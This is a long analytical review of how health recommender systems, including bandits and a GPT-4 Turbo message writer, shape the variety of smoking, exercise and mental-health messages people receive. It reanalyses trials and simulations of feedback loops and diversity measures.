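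Among employed smokers, the random-draw group opened the app on more days than the ratings group from the third month onwards (P = .007 and .008 in the last two intervals). Unemployed smokers showed no such gap. The researchers split the sample by employment after a test for a difference between employed and unemployed smokers gave P = .07, which is weak grounds for drawing separate conclusions about the two.

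### Whether variety could explain the result

The app's rules make it unlikely that the random messages were more varied and that this kept people interested. Its standard schedule sent about 85 messages in six months, so a smoker with at least that many suitable messages would have seen no repeats in either group. The ratings could change the order of the messages, and therefore the mix a person got before losing interest, but they could remove almost nothing from the list.

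Suppose 100 messages suit a smoker, 50 on social pressure with scores of 0.9 and 50 on planning with scores of 0.3. In the ratings group, about 75% of the first messages would be on social pressure, giving an effective number of topics of 1.75, compared with 2 for a random draw. By the hundredth message the smoker would have received all of them, as would someone in the random-draw group. Real scores were probably closer together, because most messages had few ratings.

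The same example suggests another explanation for the late drop in active days. An app that sends popular messages first leaves the unpopular ones until last. About 21 of the smoker's last 25 messages would be on planning, and the standard schedule would send those 25 in the sixth month. Anyone who opened the app then would find it duller than before. The ratings group's average star rating was higher in almost every interval, which counts against this explanation, but so few people rated messages that the evidence is weak.

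Hors-Fraile and colleagues offer other explanations. The groups may have differed in their trust in the app, or in income and education, which the researchers did not measure. They also suggest that some messages work even though people dislike them. One message told smokers that the tobacco industry uses child labour and urged them to stay smoke-free for the children's sake. Smokers might rate it low because it made them feel guilty, and still smoke less. The ratings group would then get it later or less often. The researchers could not test this because, after the trial, they could no longer match ratings to messages.

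Chance and patchy reporting are enough to explain the results, so the trial does not show that using ratings makes people less likely to quit, or that more varied messages help. To find out, researchers would need to record how varied each person's first ten or twenty messages were and ask everyone about smoking on the same date. If the true quit rates were 11% and 8.4%, a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group, more than ten times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

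The trial offers no evidence on belief reinforcement either. The voluntary questions covered attitudes to quitting, but Hors-Fraile and colleagues report no second round of answers to compare with the first.

### When the feedback comes from other people

The Taiwan app ignored a smoker's own ratings when choosing that smoker's messages, so smokers could not narrow what they received by rating it. The risk was that people with similar profiles would get a similar mix, even if their tastes differed. In *Health recommender systems for behavior change*, a doctoral thesis that includes the trial, Hors-Fraile (2022) expected pooled ratings to bring people useful messages they would not have chosen themselves.

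Pooled ratings can also pass on a group's mistaken beliefs. Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou (2022), in *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, give the example of nicotine replacement, which African American smokers use less than others, partly because of fears about its safety and addictiveness. If earlier African American users gave low ratings to messages about it, the system might not send those messages to a new African American user who has no such fears. The Taiwan rules would have limited this loss, since a low score only delays a message.

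In a US experiment published in 2019, Kim and colleagues tested an algorithm that chose anti-smoking adverts using each smoker's past ratings, other smokers' ratings, the content of the adverts and the smoker's characteristics. They compared it online, over time, with two simpler methods. "Best in show" picked the adverts that other smokers liked most, and "off the shelf" picked at random from the eligible ones. Gaysynsky and colleagues report that the algorithm predicted smokers' ratings more accurately than the overall averages used in best in show. Smokers shown the algorithm's choices found the adverts more persuasive than smokers shown random ones did, and were more likely to report changing their smoking.

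Best in show chooses messages using only earlier users' ratings, a comparison that PERSPeCT's first trial lacked. It did not differ significantly from random choice, either in how smokers judged the adverts or in quitting. That suggests popularity alone adds little, and that the algorithm's advantage came from tailoring adverts to the individual. But the algorithm's reported advantage over best in show was in predicting ratings, and its advantage in quitting was over random adverts. The experiment therefore leaves open whether personal feedback helps people quit more than a list of favourites would. Kim and colleagues judged the methods by accuracy, evaluations and quitting, none of which shows how varied each smoker's adverts were.

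### What evaluations of health recommenders measure

That choice of measures is typical. De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues (2021), in *Health Recommender Systems*, reviewed 73 studies of systems for the general public and found that 34 had tested the algorithm without any users. The most common measure in those 34 was precision, the share of recommended items that are relevant to the user. About a third reported recall, the share of all relevant items that the system recommends. Only six of the 73 studies were randomised trials, including the first PERSPeCT trial.

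Precision can favour a narrow selection. A system that sends a smoker only weight-control messages scores perfectly if the smoker likes them. *A method for evaluating discoverability and navigability of recommendation algorithms* similarly notes that a list of only Star Trek films may be accurate but of little use. It describes separate measures for diversity within a list, novelty, pleasant surprise, and coverage, which is how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends to anyone and can be high even when each user gets a narrow selection.

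Studies that involve users mostly add measures of health and opinion. Of the 18 such studies reviewed in *Development and Evaluation of Health Recommender Systems* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), ten looked at clinical effectiveness and seven at patients' views. *The evaluation of health recommender systems* (2024) covers 36 papers and lists the outcomes they measured as accuracy, engagement, clinical or behavioural outcomes and participants' perspectives. Its reviewers had a form for recording each study, published in *Evaluation of health recommender systems* (Ananthakrishnan, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024). They could have entered a measure of the range of messages in the form's open field for outcomes, but its examples of main findings were accuracy, health outcomes, engagement and drop-out. The Taiwan researchers also classified their own trial under more than 30 headings, from the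 type of phone to the theory of behaviour change, and none concerns the range of messages a person receives.

Proposals for evaluating health recommender systems have begun to include the range of what they recommend. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an Evaluation Index System for Health Recommender Systems*, asked 18 experts, most of them in medicine, nursing or public health, to agree on criteria for judging these systems. Their final list of 18 criteria includes coverage and the diversity of results. The experts gave each of these about 2% of the total weight, compared with 29% for safety.

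## Exercise messages chosen by a bandit or by a language model

One field study, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), does report the mix of messages people received. It sent 54 people one message a day for four weeks to encourage exercise, and recorded which behaviour change technique each message used.

At a time they chose, participants answered a few questions about their mood, stress and confidence, and wrote a short note about their day. The app replied with one message, which they rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). The system learned from that rating alone. Each message used one of four techniques: prompting people to track their own activity (self-monitoring), telling them what others are doing (social comparison), stressing the benefits of exercise (gain framing), or stressing the downsides of skipping it (loss framing).

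A standard catalogue of behaviour change techniques lists 93, but the researchers used only four because a learning algorithm needs many more ratings for each additional option it compares. Even before anyone rated a message, the need for ratings had therefore narrowed what participants could receive.

Each day the app picked one of five approaches at random, so participants received a mixture of them over the four weeks:

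| Approach | What chose the technique | Who or what wrote the message | Learned from ratings | Messages | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Random draw | Psychologists | No | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists | Yes | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | No | 188 | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model | Language model | Unclear | 198 | 3.89 |
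| Bandit with language model | Bandit | Language model | Yes | 183 | 3.79 |

The psychologists' four templates were fixed texts, one for each technique. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was several generations old by 2026. It read the participant's answers and note before writing.

### How Thompson sampling explores

A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one option, observes a reward and adjusts its later picks, while still trying other options in case they earn a higher reward. Here the options were the four techniques and the reward was the rating.

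Both bandits in the study used Thompson sampling, which William Thompson published in 1933. For each technique, the bandit tracks the estimated average rating and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each message, it draws one random number per technique from the range of averages that are still plausible, and it sends a message using the technique with the highest number. It then updates that technique's estimate with the new rating.

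Suppose gain framing has 100 ratings averaging 3.7 and loss framing has four averaging 3.1. If single ratings typically fall about one point from their average, the first average is accurate to about 0.1 and the second only to about 0.5. A rule that always sent the framing with the higher average would never send a loss-framed message again. Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each framing and sends the one with the higher draw. It might draw 3.65 for gain framing and 3.9 for loss framing, and so send the loss-framed message. With these ratings, loss framing gets the higher draw about 12% of the time.

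If the recipient then rates the message 2, the average for loss framing falls to 2.88 and its chance of winning the next draw falls to about 4%. If the recipient rates it 5, the average rises to 3.48 and the chance to about 32%. Had the original 3.1 come from 100 ratings instead of four, loss framing would have won about one draw in 90,000. The bandit keeps trying an option until there is enough evidence to rule it out, so its exploration fades as ratings accumulate, unlike that of a rule that picks one message in ten at random.

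The researchers called their bandits contextual because the bandits also used each person's answers to the daily questions. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a bandit's prediction, which adds a number that depends on the person's answers to a number that depends on the technique. The first number is the same for all four techniques, so it can't change which one wins. If the software followed the published formula, each bandit was shared by all participants and learned which technique they rated best in general. The ratings would eventually have narrowed everyone's messages in the same direction, regardless of individual taste.

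The two papers describe the same 54 people and 941 ratings, so they count as one study. Song and colleagues call the daily score "message acceptance" and Hofer's paper calls it "helpfulness", but a person can accept a pleasant message that does not help.

### What the ratings rewarded

People rated the language model's messages about a point higher than the templates, whether a bandit or the model had picked the technique. Letting a bandit choose the technique made no significant difference to the ratings of either kind of message. In interviews, participants attributed the gap to whether a message took account of what they had written. One had sometimes written a whole paragraph and been asked only to record the minutes walked. In another case, the mention of a close relative's death received a generic reply.

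The templates had other disadvantages. The language model's example messages are several times as long, and there were only four template texts. The average participant received about seven template messages over the four weeks, and so read some texts more than once.

This makes the rating a poor way to compare the techniques. The bandit with templates never saw what participants wrote, so it would have counted a 1 from a grieving participant against the technique it had picked, although any of the four templates would probably have earned the same score. People also differ in how generously they rate. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 adults judged generated exercise messages, and differences between the raters accounted for 54–81% of the variation in scores. A bandit that pools everyone's ratings without allowing for this needs far more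 ratings to tell two techniques apart.

### Where the concentration came from

When a language model chose the technique, it picked gain framing for 60–70% of messages. The bandits spread their choices more evenly. Hofer and colleagues don't report how often each approach used each technique, but their totals allow an estimate. Across all five approaches, 404 of the 936 messages with a recorded technique used gain framing. The two approaches in which the model chose freely sent 386 messages, which would account for 232 to 270 of the 404. A random draw would have added about 45, leaving roughly 90 to 130 for the two bandits, or 24–34% of their 374 messages.

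The effective number of techniques is calculated from entropy in the same way as the effective number of topics. It requires the full split of messages across techniques, so these figures are only an illustration. A model that used gain framing for 65% of its messages and divided the rest equally would score 2.8 out of 4, or less if the rest were divided unevenly. A bandit that used gain framing for 30% and divided the rest equally would score just under 4. The score for all the messages together is 3.7 (404 on gain framing, 227 on self-monitoring, 153 on loss framing and 152 on social comparison).

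The evidence suggests that relevance feedback did not narrow what people were told. The first language model treated every day as new and received no ratings, yet its messages were about as concentrated as those of the model with a history, so ratings do not explain the concentration. The two approaches that certainly learned from ratings produced the broader mix.

The second model may not have seen ratings either. Hofer and colleagues list past ratings among its inputs, but the instructions they print give it only earlier messages, up to five of them. The instructions call these messages the user's own history in one place and messages sent to different users in another. The researchers suggest that this history reinforced the model's early choices. It could have added a few percentage points, since they give a single range for both models, but a model without any history had already reached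 at least 60%.

The instructions offer a simpler explanation. Both models received a score from −3 to +3 for whether a person cares more about avoiding losses or making gains, with a note linking negative scores to loss framing and positive scores to gain framing. If most of the students scored above zero, the model may have followed the note, and the concentration would be a result of ordinary tailoring. Or GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured cheerful messages whatever the score. Running the same instructions on invented participants, with scores spread evenly across the scale, would help show which explanation is right.

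The model with a history appears to narrow the range of messages compared with a random draw, but it narrows it little or no more than the same model without a history.

Counts of techniques also miss changes within a technique. The psychologists' loss-framed template warned of weight gain, poor sleep and long-term heart problems. Song and colleagues print three loss-framed messages written by the language model, which mention stress, disturbed sleep, low energy and lost moments of relaxation, but not weight or the heart. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a log of techniques would record all four texts as loss framing.

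### What a longer loop might drop

Loss-framed messages had the lowest average rating, 2.93, against 3.74 for gain-framed messages. Part of the gap is because the language model, whose messages scored higher in general, wrote most of the gain-framed ones. After adjusting for which approach produced each message, the gap shrinks from 0.81 to 0.53 points.

A bandit can still act on a gap of half a point. Individual ratings in the study varied by about 1.3 points around their average. With 40 ratings of each technique, loss framing would beat gain framing in about 3% of Thompson sampling's draws, and with 100 of each, in about 0.2%. Each bandit collected fewer than 200 ratings across all four techniques, so both were probably still exploring when the study ended. If all 54 participants had rated a message from the same bandit every day, it would have had 200 ratings within four days. The bandits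 may therefore have spread their choices evenly because they had learned so little. Simulations are a better way to study what happens after months of ratings.

Whether people would lose anything is uncertain. Research on loss framing gives mixed results, and Hofer and colleagues included it partly as a contrast to gain framing. But a person who gets only gain-framed messages may hear little about the risks of inactivity.

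Negative messages can also become rarer when the algorithm is rewarded for changes in behaviour. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on REINFORCE, a six-month trial of daily texts to people with type 2 diabetes. The trial used reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes bandits. The algorithm learned from electronic pill bottles that recorded when patients opened them. It sent many negatively framed messages at first, then fewer of them and more positively framed ones. Patients took their medicine on 81% of days with a negative message and 76% of days with a positive one. Because the algorithm chose who got which message, the comparison doesn't show that negative messages worked better, but it gives no sign that they were failing.

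### What participants said about variety

Hofer and colleagues interviewed nine participants at the end. Several said they had come across approaches they would not have looked for. One thought that people left to choose were "only gonna stick to like one type". Another, who described themselves as very competitive, found that comparisons with others could help or hurt depending on their mood that day. A third expected that unchanging messages would become boring.

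The second remark is the most useful for judging feedback loops. If the same message can help on one day and harm on another, its average rating hides the days on which it helped, and a system that drops the message because of that average also loses its benefit on those days.

The interviews are weak evidence for the bandit. Participants received messages from a mixture of approaches, so nobody spent four weeks with a bandit or a language model alone. The variety they liked came from the study's design as much as from Thompson sampling. The nine interviewees were volunteers who had stayed to the end and earned up to 90 Canadian dollars. The interviewers explained the four techniques and then asked whether the variation had helped.

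Of the 93 people who enrolled in the study, 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 answered the final questionnaire. Most were university students or other young adults with university ties, and the average age was 22. The study continued into their final exams. Neither paper reports whether participants exercised more after a varied run of messages than after a repetitive one.

The final questionnaire touches on belief reinforcement. Song and colleagues compared, before and after, 28 people's answers to 24 statements about exercise, including "I think exercising is a waste of time." After correction for the number of tests, no statement showed a significant change. Even a clear change could not have been attributed to the ratings alone, because the same people had received messages from approaches with and without feedback.

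### Learned texts against random ones

Trials that compare messages chosen by a learning algorithm with messages chosen at random can test narrowing more directly, and two have published the mix of messages sent to each group. In both, the algorithm learned from steps or mood instead of ratings of the messages, so neither tests relevance feedback in the strict sense. They still show how far the algorithm's mix of messages moved from a random one.

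In the DIAMANTE trial, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group got texts that Thompson sampling selected to increase the next day's steps, another got random texts, and a control group got only a weekly question about mood. The daily texts included feedback on steps and a motivational message of one of three types:

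| Motivational message | Random group | Learned group |
|---|---|---|
| None that day | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Capability (benefits of walking) | 24.8% | 37.2% |
| Motivation (confidence) | 25.6% | 19.3% |
| Opportunity (places and chances to walk) | 25.2% | 34.2% |

On days with a message, the random group received a mix of 3.0 effective types and the learned group 2.9. For the four types of step feedback, both groups had 4.0. Even after 24 weeks, the algorithm had narrowed the range only slightly. These are group totals, so individuals could have received narrower mixes.

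The algorithm mainly learned to send messages more often. Confidence messages were the only motivational type that became rarer, with about 32 per person over the trial in the learned group compared with 43 in the random group. Messages about the benefits of walking rose from about 42 in the random group to 62 in the learned group. Each type had only 18 different texts, so a small shift between types can noticeably increase repetition. Someone in the learned group would have seen each text about benefits three or four times, compared with two or three in the random group.

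Over the trial, daily steps rose by about 606 in the learned group, 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group. The learned group received more messages, and the algorithm chose what time of day to send them, so the trial doesn't show that the choice of content caused the gain. Among participants recruited online, the learned group's steps didn't rise significantly faster than the others'.

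The StayWell trial, reported in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It assigned 1,121 adults to 60 days of tips chosen by a learning algorithm, tips chosen at random, or no tips. Everyone rated their mood each day from 1 to 9, and the algorithm was designed to raise that rating. It chose among six categories of tip, such as tolerating distress or getting on with other people, and could also send nothing.

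The random and learned groups received almost identical mixes of tips. The average person got between 8.1 and 8.5 tips from each category in the random group and between 8.0 and 8.4 in the learned group. Nobody in either group got more than 18 tips from a single category in roughly 58 days. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues describe the learned group's distribution as more variable, but these figures hardly show it.

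The algorithm probably had little to learn from, because it built a separate model for each person from fewer than 60 days of mood scores, some of them missing. In two earlier StayWell trials, *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* found no significant difference in mood between types of message. *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* reports that an even earlier attempt to compare learned and random tips failed because a coding error gave everyone random ones. In the 2025 trial, symptoms of depression fell by 3.1 points with learned tips, 2.5 with random tips and 2.7 with neither, on a scale from 0 to 24. Chance could explain the differences (P = .23).

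REINFORCE doesn't allow this comparison because its control group of 31 patients received no messages. The 13.6-point advantage in pill-taking for the 29 patients who got texts may come from receiving reminders, whatever their content.

### Message fatigue

The usual argument for varying messages is that people lose interest as messages keep arriving, which is called message fatigue. Effects on exercise often fade. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes the first trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks. Over 42 days, 37 adults were randomised up to five times a day to receive a suggestion or not. Song and colleagues note that the suggestions raised step counts immediately, but the gains shrank over time. No group in the trial received suggestions chosen by a learning algorithm. In *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents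 (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, a pilot with fewer than 20 teenagers, messages raised heart rates in the second week but not the third.

Learning from behaviour doesn't seem to stop the effect of messages from fading. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports on 7,711 people in four groups, who received nudges chosen by reinforcement learning, random nudges, fixed nudges or none. The reinforcement learning group walked 221 more steps a day than the random group in the first month and 149 more in the second. Steps fell in all four groups, including the one without nudges, so the messages did not cause all of the decline.

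Repeating the same wording seems to annoy people, although the evidence is thin. *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016) compared personalised texts with an unchanging weekly reminder. Nobody who got the reminder said it had helped them exercise more often, while 80% of those who got the personalised texts said they had. But judging by the percentages, probably only a handful of people answered, and the two groups' messages differed in more than wording.

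The number of messages may matter as much as their variety. In StayWell, people who got only the daily mood question answered it 81% of the time, compared with 76% for those who also got random tips and 74% for those who got tips chosen by a learning algorithm. The difference between the two tip groups is small. People who always received a comment on their mood score also replied slightly less often (76%) than those who received a comment a third of the time (80%).

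REINFORCE appears to be a counterexample. Its patients each received about 177 texts over six months, but only 28 different ones on average, so a typical text arrived about six times. Lauffenburger and colleagues found that patients took their medicine most reliably when a negative message, or one reporting their own recent record, came two days in a row. But the algorithm may have kept sending those messages to patients who were already taking their pills, so the finding does not show that repetition helps.

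## Simulated feedback loops over months and years

Most trials so far have lasted between one and six months, and few participants rated many messages. To study what a feedback loop does over years, researchers simulate one with artificial users who follow rules the researchers wrote. The results depend on both the recommender and those rules, and researchers need a separate run without the recommender to distinguish their effects.

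### A minimum share for every type of message

Suppose a smoker's ratings average 4.0 stars for messages about the benefits of quitting, 3.8 for messages about medicines and 3.5 for each of two other types. A programme that always sends the best-rated type will never send another message about medicines, although chance alone could easily produce a 0.2-star gap.

If the programme sends the best-rated type 80% of the time and otherwise draws at random from all four, each type makes up at least 5% of messages, or 1.5 in 30 days on average. The average rating drops only from 4.0 to 3.94, but the mix is still lopsided (85/5/5/5, or about 1.8 effective types out of 4). About one smoker in five would get no message about medicines in a given month (0.95³⁰ = 21%), so any message that everyone must see needs a fixed date. Even if the smoker rates everything, the programme needs an average of 200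 days to collect ten ratings of a type that it sends 5% of the time.

Clipping means setting limits on an algorithm's probabilities. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, use it in a bandit for health prompts so that researchers get enough data to compare every option, with variety for the recipient as a side effect. Some programmes clip the probability of sending any message at all. Later versions of the walking app HeartSteps kept that probability between 0.005 and 0.2, according to *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025). A minimum that low would do little for variety, because a type of message held at 0.005 in a daily programme would be sent once every 200 days on average.

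### Interest that grows with exposure

In the toy case, the smoker's tastes never change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if recommendations change a user's tastes. In its model, a user has a number for each item, positive for interest and negative for dislike, and the number can change each time the system shows the item. The paper measures how far the user's interests have moved by squaring the change in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root.

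A loop is weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any limit, however high, at some point, even if it later shrinks. It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above every limit, however high.

Weak degeneracy is certain if, above some level of interest, another showing always has a chance of raising interest and, below that level, always has a chance of lowering it. Strong degeneracy is certain if, in addition, no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and each showing, on average, raises very high interest and lowers very low interest by at least some minimum amount. Interest can also run to extremes in other ways. For example, it can grow by a fixed percentage at every showing, in which case the changes have no maximum size.

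The weak condition can be met without any reinforcement. If a coin toss decided whether a smoker's interest in medicines rose or fell by one point each day, the interest would eventually pass any limit, given unlimited time. Only strong degeneracy describes an interest that reinforces itself.

Jiang and colleagues study the user's part in the loop separately from the system's. To isolate the user's part, which they call the echo chamber, they imagine a system that always shows the same item and work out how interest in it changes. To study the system's part, the filter bubble, they take a user whose interests do run to extremes and compare ways of choosing items. If the interest reinforces itself and the system keeps showing the item, the choice of algorithm affects only how fast the interest becomes extreme.

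The simplest version of the user's part is a formula:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

In two simulated runs, a smoker's interest in weight-control messages starts at 2, b is set to zero, and the system sends the same 30 messages. Each message raises interest by 5% if k is 0.05 and lowers it by 5% if k is −0.05, so interest ends at 8.6 in the first run and 0.4 in the second.

For the full simulation, Jiang and colleagues gave one user 100 items and showed five at each step for 5,000 steps. The user clicked on an item with a probability that depended on interest, 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at 1. Each item had its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click added the step to the user's interest and a missed click subtracted it. They compared five ways of choosing:

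| How the system chose | Speed at which interests moved to extremes |
|---|---|
| Knew each item's step size and showed the largest | Fastest |
| Knew the user's current interests and showed the highest | Second |
| Thompson sampling, the method used for the exercise messages | Third |
| Upper confidence bound, a bandit that favours items it has rarely shown | Fourth |
| Random choice | Slowest |

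Every system except random choice soon narrowed to five items out of 100, those in which the user's interest grew fastest with clicks. The two bandits explored only until they had found those items. Even random choice moved the user's interests away from where they started, so showing varied items did not prevent interests from changing.

Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item must become extreme, but their own rule implies otherwise for about half of the items. Those items have a negative step, meaning that a click lowers interest, so high interest tends to fall and low interest tends to recover. The extremes come from the items with positive steps, which the systems selected.

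The simulation also runs for 25,000 showings, five at each of 5,000 steps, which would take 68 years at one message a day. With the largest step size and a click every time, six months of daily messages could raise a smoker's interest in one item by 1.8, and the chance of a click from 50% to 86%. But the step sizes were assumed without data from real people.

### Remedies for a degenerate loop

When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to a system with access to the user's interests, those interests became extreme sooner, because the errors led the system to items in which the user's interest grew faster than in the items it initially ranked highest. Larger errors slowed the process. A 20% random draw keeps messages varied, but in this model it might therefore also uncover the topic that a person is most prone to become fixated on.

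They recommend that systems keep exploring at random and keep adding items. In tests over 10,000 steps with pools that grew at different rates, Thompson sampling stopped driving interests to extremes only when the pool gained five new items at every step, as many as the system showed each time. Random choice and the upper confidence bound needed only about 500 new items over the whole run, although interests still rose slowly under the upper confidence bound. For a programme that sends one message a day, the equivalent would be 365 new messages in the first year with Thompson sampling and about 19 with the other two methods.

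A cap on repeats also works in theory, since interest in an item can't grow without limit if the system shows it only a limited number of times. The Taiwan smoking app sent nobody the same message more than three times. But an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and the app could still send dozens of different messages about social pressure.

### Messages that wear out

Message fatigue is the opposite of this kind of reinforcement. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) proposed a bandit in which an option's reward falls each time the system selects it and recovers while it goes unselected. Li and colleagues build on that model with a version of Thompson sampling that estimates each option's current state as well as its lasting effect. On data from a physical activity trial and a bipolar disorder trial, their method chose better than existing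 ones.

Habituation can produce variety without any exploration. In the earlier example, the smoker's message types were rated 4.0, 3.8, 3.5 and 3.5. If each message lowers its type's appeal by 0.3 stars and each day of rest restores 0.1, up to the starting level, a programme that always sends the most appealing type will alternate between the top two for five days. It will send the benefits of quitting on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and medicines on Tuesday and Thursday. By Saturday, both will have fallen below 3.5, so the programme will send one of the other types.

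This works only if the programme tracks current appeal. A programme that averages all the smoker's past ratings will take longer to detect that a favourite has lost its appeal. The effect of always sending the best message on the range of messages people receive therefore depends partly on whether repetition makes them like a message more or tire of it, and the two models are based on opposite assumptions about this.

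### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, based their simulation on records of real purchases and music listening. The Amazon data, from US customers who volunteered their purchase histories, cover 1,021 people and 1,448 kinds of product, such as coffee, after filtering. The Last.fm data cover 366 people's listening across 9,254 artists. For each day of two years, the simulation kept the number of things each person really bought or played but replaced their choices with simulated ones.

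At each simulated choice, a person follows the recommender with a probability called the adoption rate, which the researchers set at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. A person who follows it picks from its top 20 items and is more likely to pick those with higher scores. Otherwise, the person chooses from a list made up of 40% items popular with everyone, 40% their own past favourites and 20% items new to them. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the choices people have made, including those it influenced. The researchers ran each of eight recommenders this way five times.

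They measure range with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Here it is calculated from the number of times a person chose each item. It is the sum of the differences between all pairs of these counts, with each pair counted twice, divided by 2 × (number of items)² × (average count per item). It is 0 if the person chose every item equally often, and it approaches 1 as a few items dominate. A smoker who gets 20, 4, 3 and 3 messages on four topics has a Gini coefficient of 104 ÷ (2 × 16 × 7.5) = 0.43.

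The coefficient can describe one person's choices or everyone's combined, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten smokers each hear about two topics and no two smokers share a topic, so the group hears about 20. If a recommender then sends everyone the same four popular topics, each person's range doubles, while the group's shrinks from 20 topics to four. This combination is the "diversity paradox" of the title. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which the collective effect depended on the method. Collaborative filtering concentrated sales on fewer items, while a content-based recommender spread them out.

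| Result of the simulation | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual range after two years, as adoption rises | Changes little, wider with some recommenders | Clearly wider with every recommender |
| Individual range month by month, at any fixed adoption rate | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Collective range after two years, as adoption rises | Usually narrower | Changes little |
| Overlap between different people's choices, as adoption rises | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |

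The SpectralCF recommender had the largest collective effect, on the Amazon data. The pooled Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with an earlier version of the model in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. After two years, the individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender. The drop occurred among people who bought a moderate amount or a lot. The coefficient hardly changed for the tenth of people who bought the least, which the researchers attributed to recommenders learning too little about them.

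### How much of the shrinkage the recommender causes

The 2026 paper's main finding, shown in the second row of the table, is that each person's range shrank over time at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the wider range in the snapshot illusory and conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

But the individual Gini coefficient rose along a similar path even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows the recommender. The snapshot compares runs at the same month, month 24, which isolates the recommender's effect. On Last.fm, people who followed recommendations had a more even mix than people who didn't, whichever recommender they used. On Amazon the differences were slight, and a few recommenders left people with a slightly less even mix at middling adoption rates. The recommender therefore caused little or none of the decline in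 evenness, and the wider range on Last.fm was still there after two years.

Part of the decline comes from how the simulated people choose, which creates a feedback loop even when no recommender is running. Four-fifths of the list they use without the recommender consists of popular items and their own favourites. The formula for their preferences also multiplies an item's popularity by the person's own Gini coefficient, so people whose choices are already uneven are drawn more strongly to popular items. If one item has 1,000 purchases and another has 10, a person with a coefficient of 0.3 is about four times as likely to choose the popular item, and a person with a coefficient of 0.6 is 15 times as likely. These figures leave out the formula's random noise and its small bonus for rare items, and they assume a middling setting for how strictly people follow their preferences.

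Another part of the decline may come from the way the Gini coefficient is calculated. It covers only items the person has chosen at least once, so it does not reflect how many there are. The smoker with 20, 4, 3 and 3 messages on four topics has a coefficient of 0.43 and 2.7 effective topics. A smoker with 15 messages on each of two topics has a coefficient of 0 and 2 effective topics. The second smoker therefore has the greater range by the Gini coefficient, despite hearing about fewer topics.

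This matters over time if each month's figure covers the person's whole history to date, as the definition implies. A shopper who buys coffee and one new product every month would have a Gini coefficient of 0 after one month, 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two years, although their habits never changed and their list of products grew to 25. Barlacchi and colleagues also report a fast rise that levels off for Last.fm. Their appendix charts how many items each person reached, but their conclusion that individual range shrinks is based on the Gini coefficient.

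The more even mix with SpectralCF on Last.fm is also less encouraging because, as Barlacchi and colleagues point out, it came from people spreading their listening across artists they already played, with hardly any new ones.

Real people's choices may also narrow without a recommender, if they judge unfamiliar items by familiar ones as the simulated users of Aridor and colleagues did. In their worked example, a person who gets a value of 0.5 from one item comes to expect 0.25 from its neighbours and 0.125 from an item further away, so the next choice is close by. A cautious person may stay close even after a bad experience, because the neighbouring items are more familiar. The simulated recommender widened the range of users' choices by giving them information about distant items. But it already had data on how much people in general would value every item, which a health programme doesn't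 have.

### Loops that run on ratings

Barlacchi and colleagues left out rating data because people rate a thing once but buy or play it repeatedly. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, however, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) trained a matrix factorisation model, the same family of method as PERSPeCT's, on 94,157 film ratings by 1,000 MovieLens users. In each round, the model recommended films, the simulated users watched and rated them all, and the model was retrained.

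The study measured range as the average distance between films, based on 1,128 descriptive tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". The films people had rated before the simulation were 6.75 apart on average. The films recommended in the tenth round were 6.30 apart, about 7% less. Each round in that run recommended 100 films, so watching them all over ten rounds would take nearly three years at one film a day.

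The design limits what this shows in two ways. Every simulated user gave each film the rating the model had predicted, so the model's errors were never corrected. A real smoker, though, can give two stars to a message the system predicted would get five. The simulation also had no run without a recommender, so the fall can't be compared with any drift in people's own choices.

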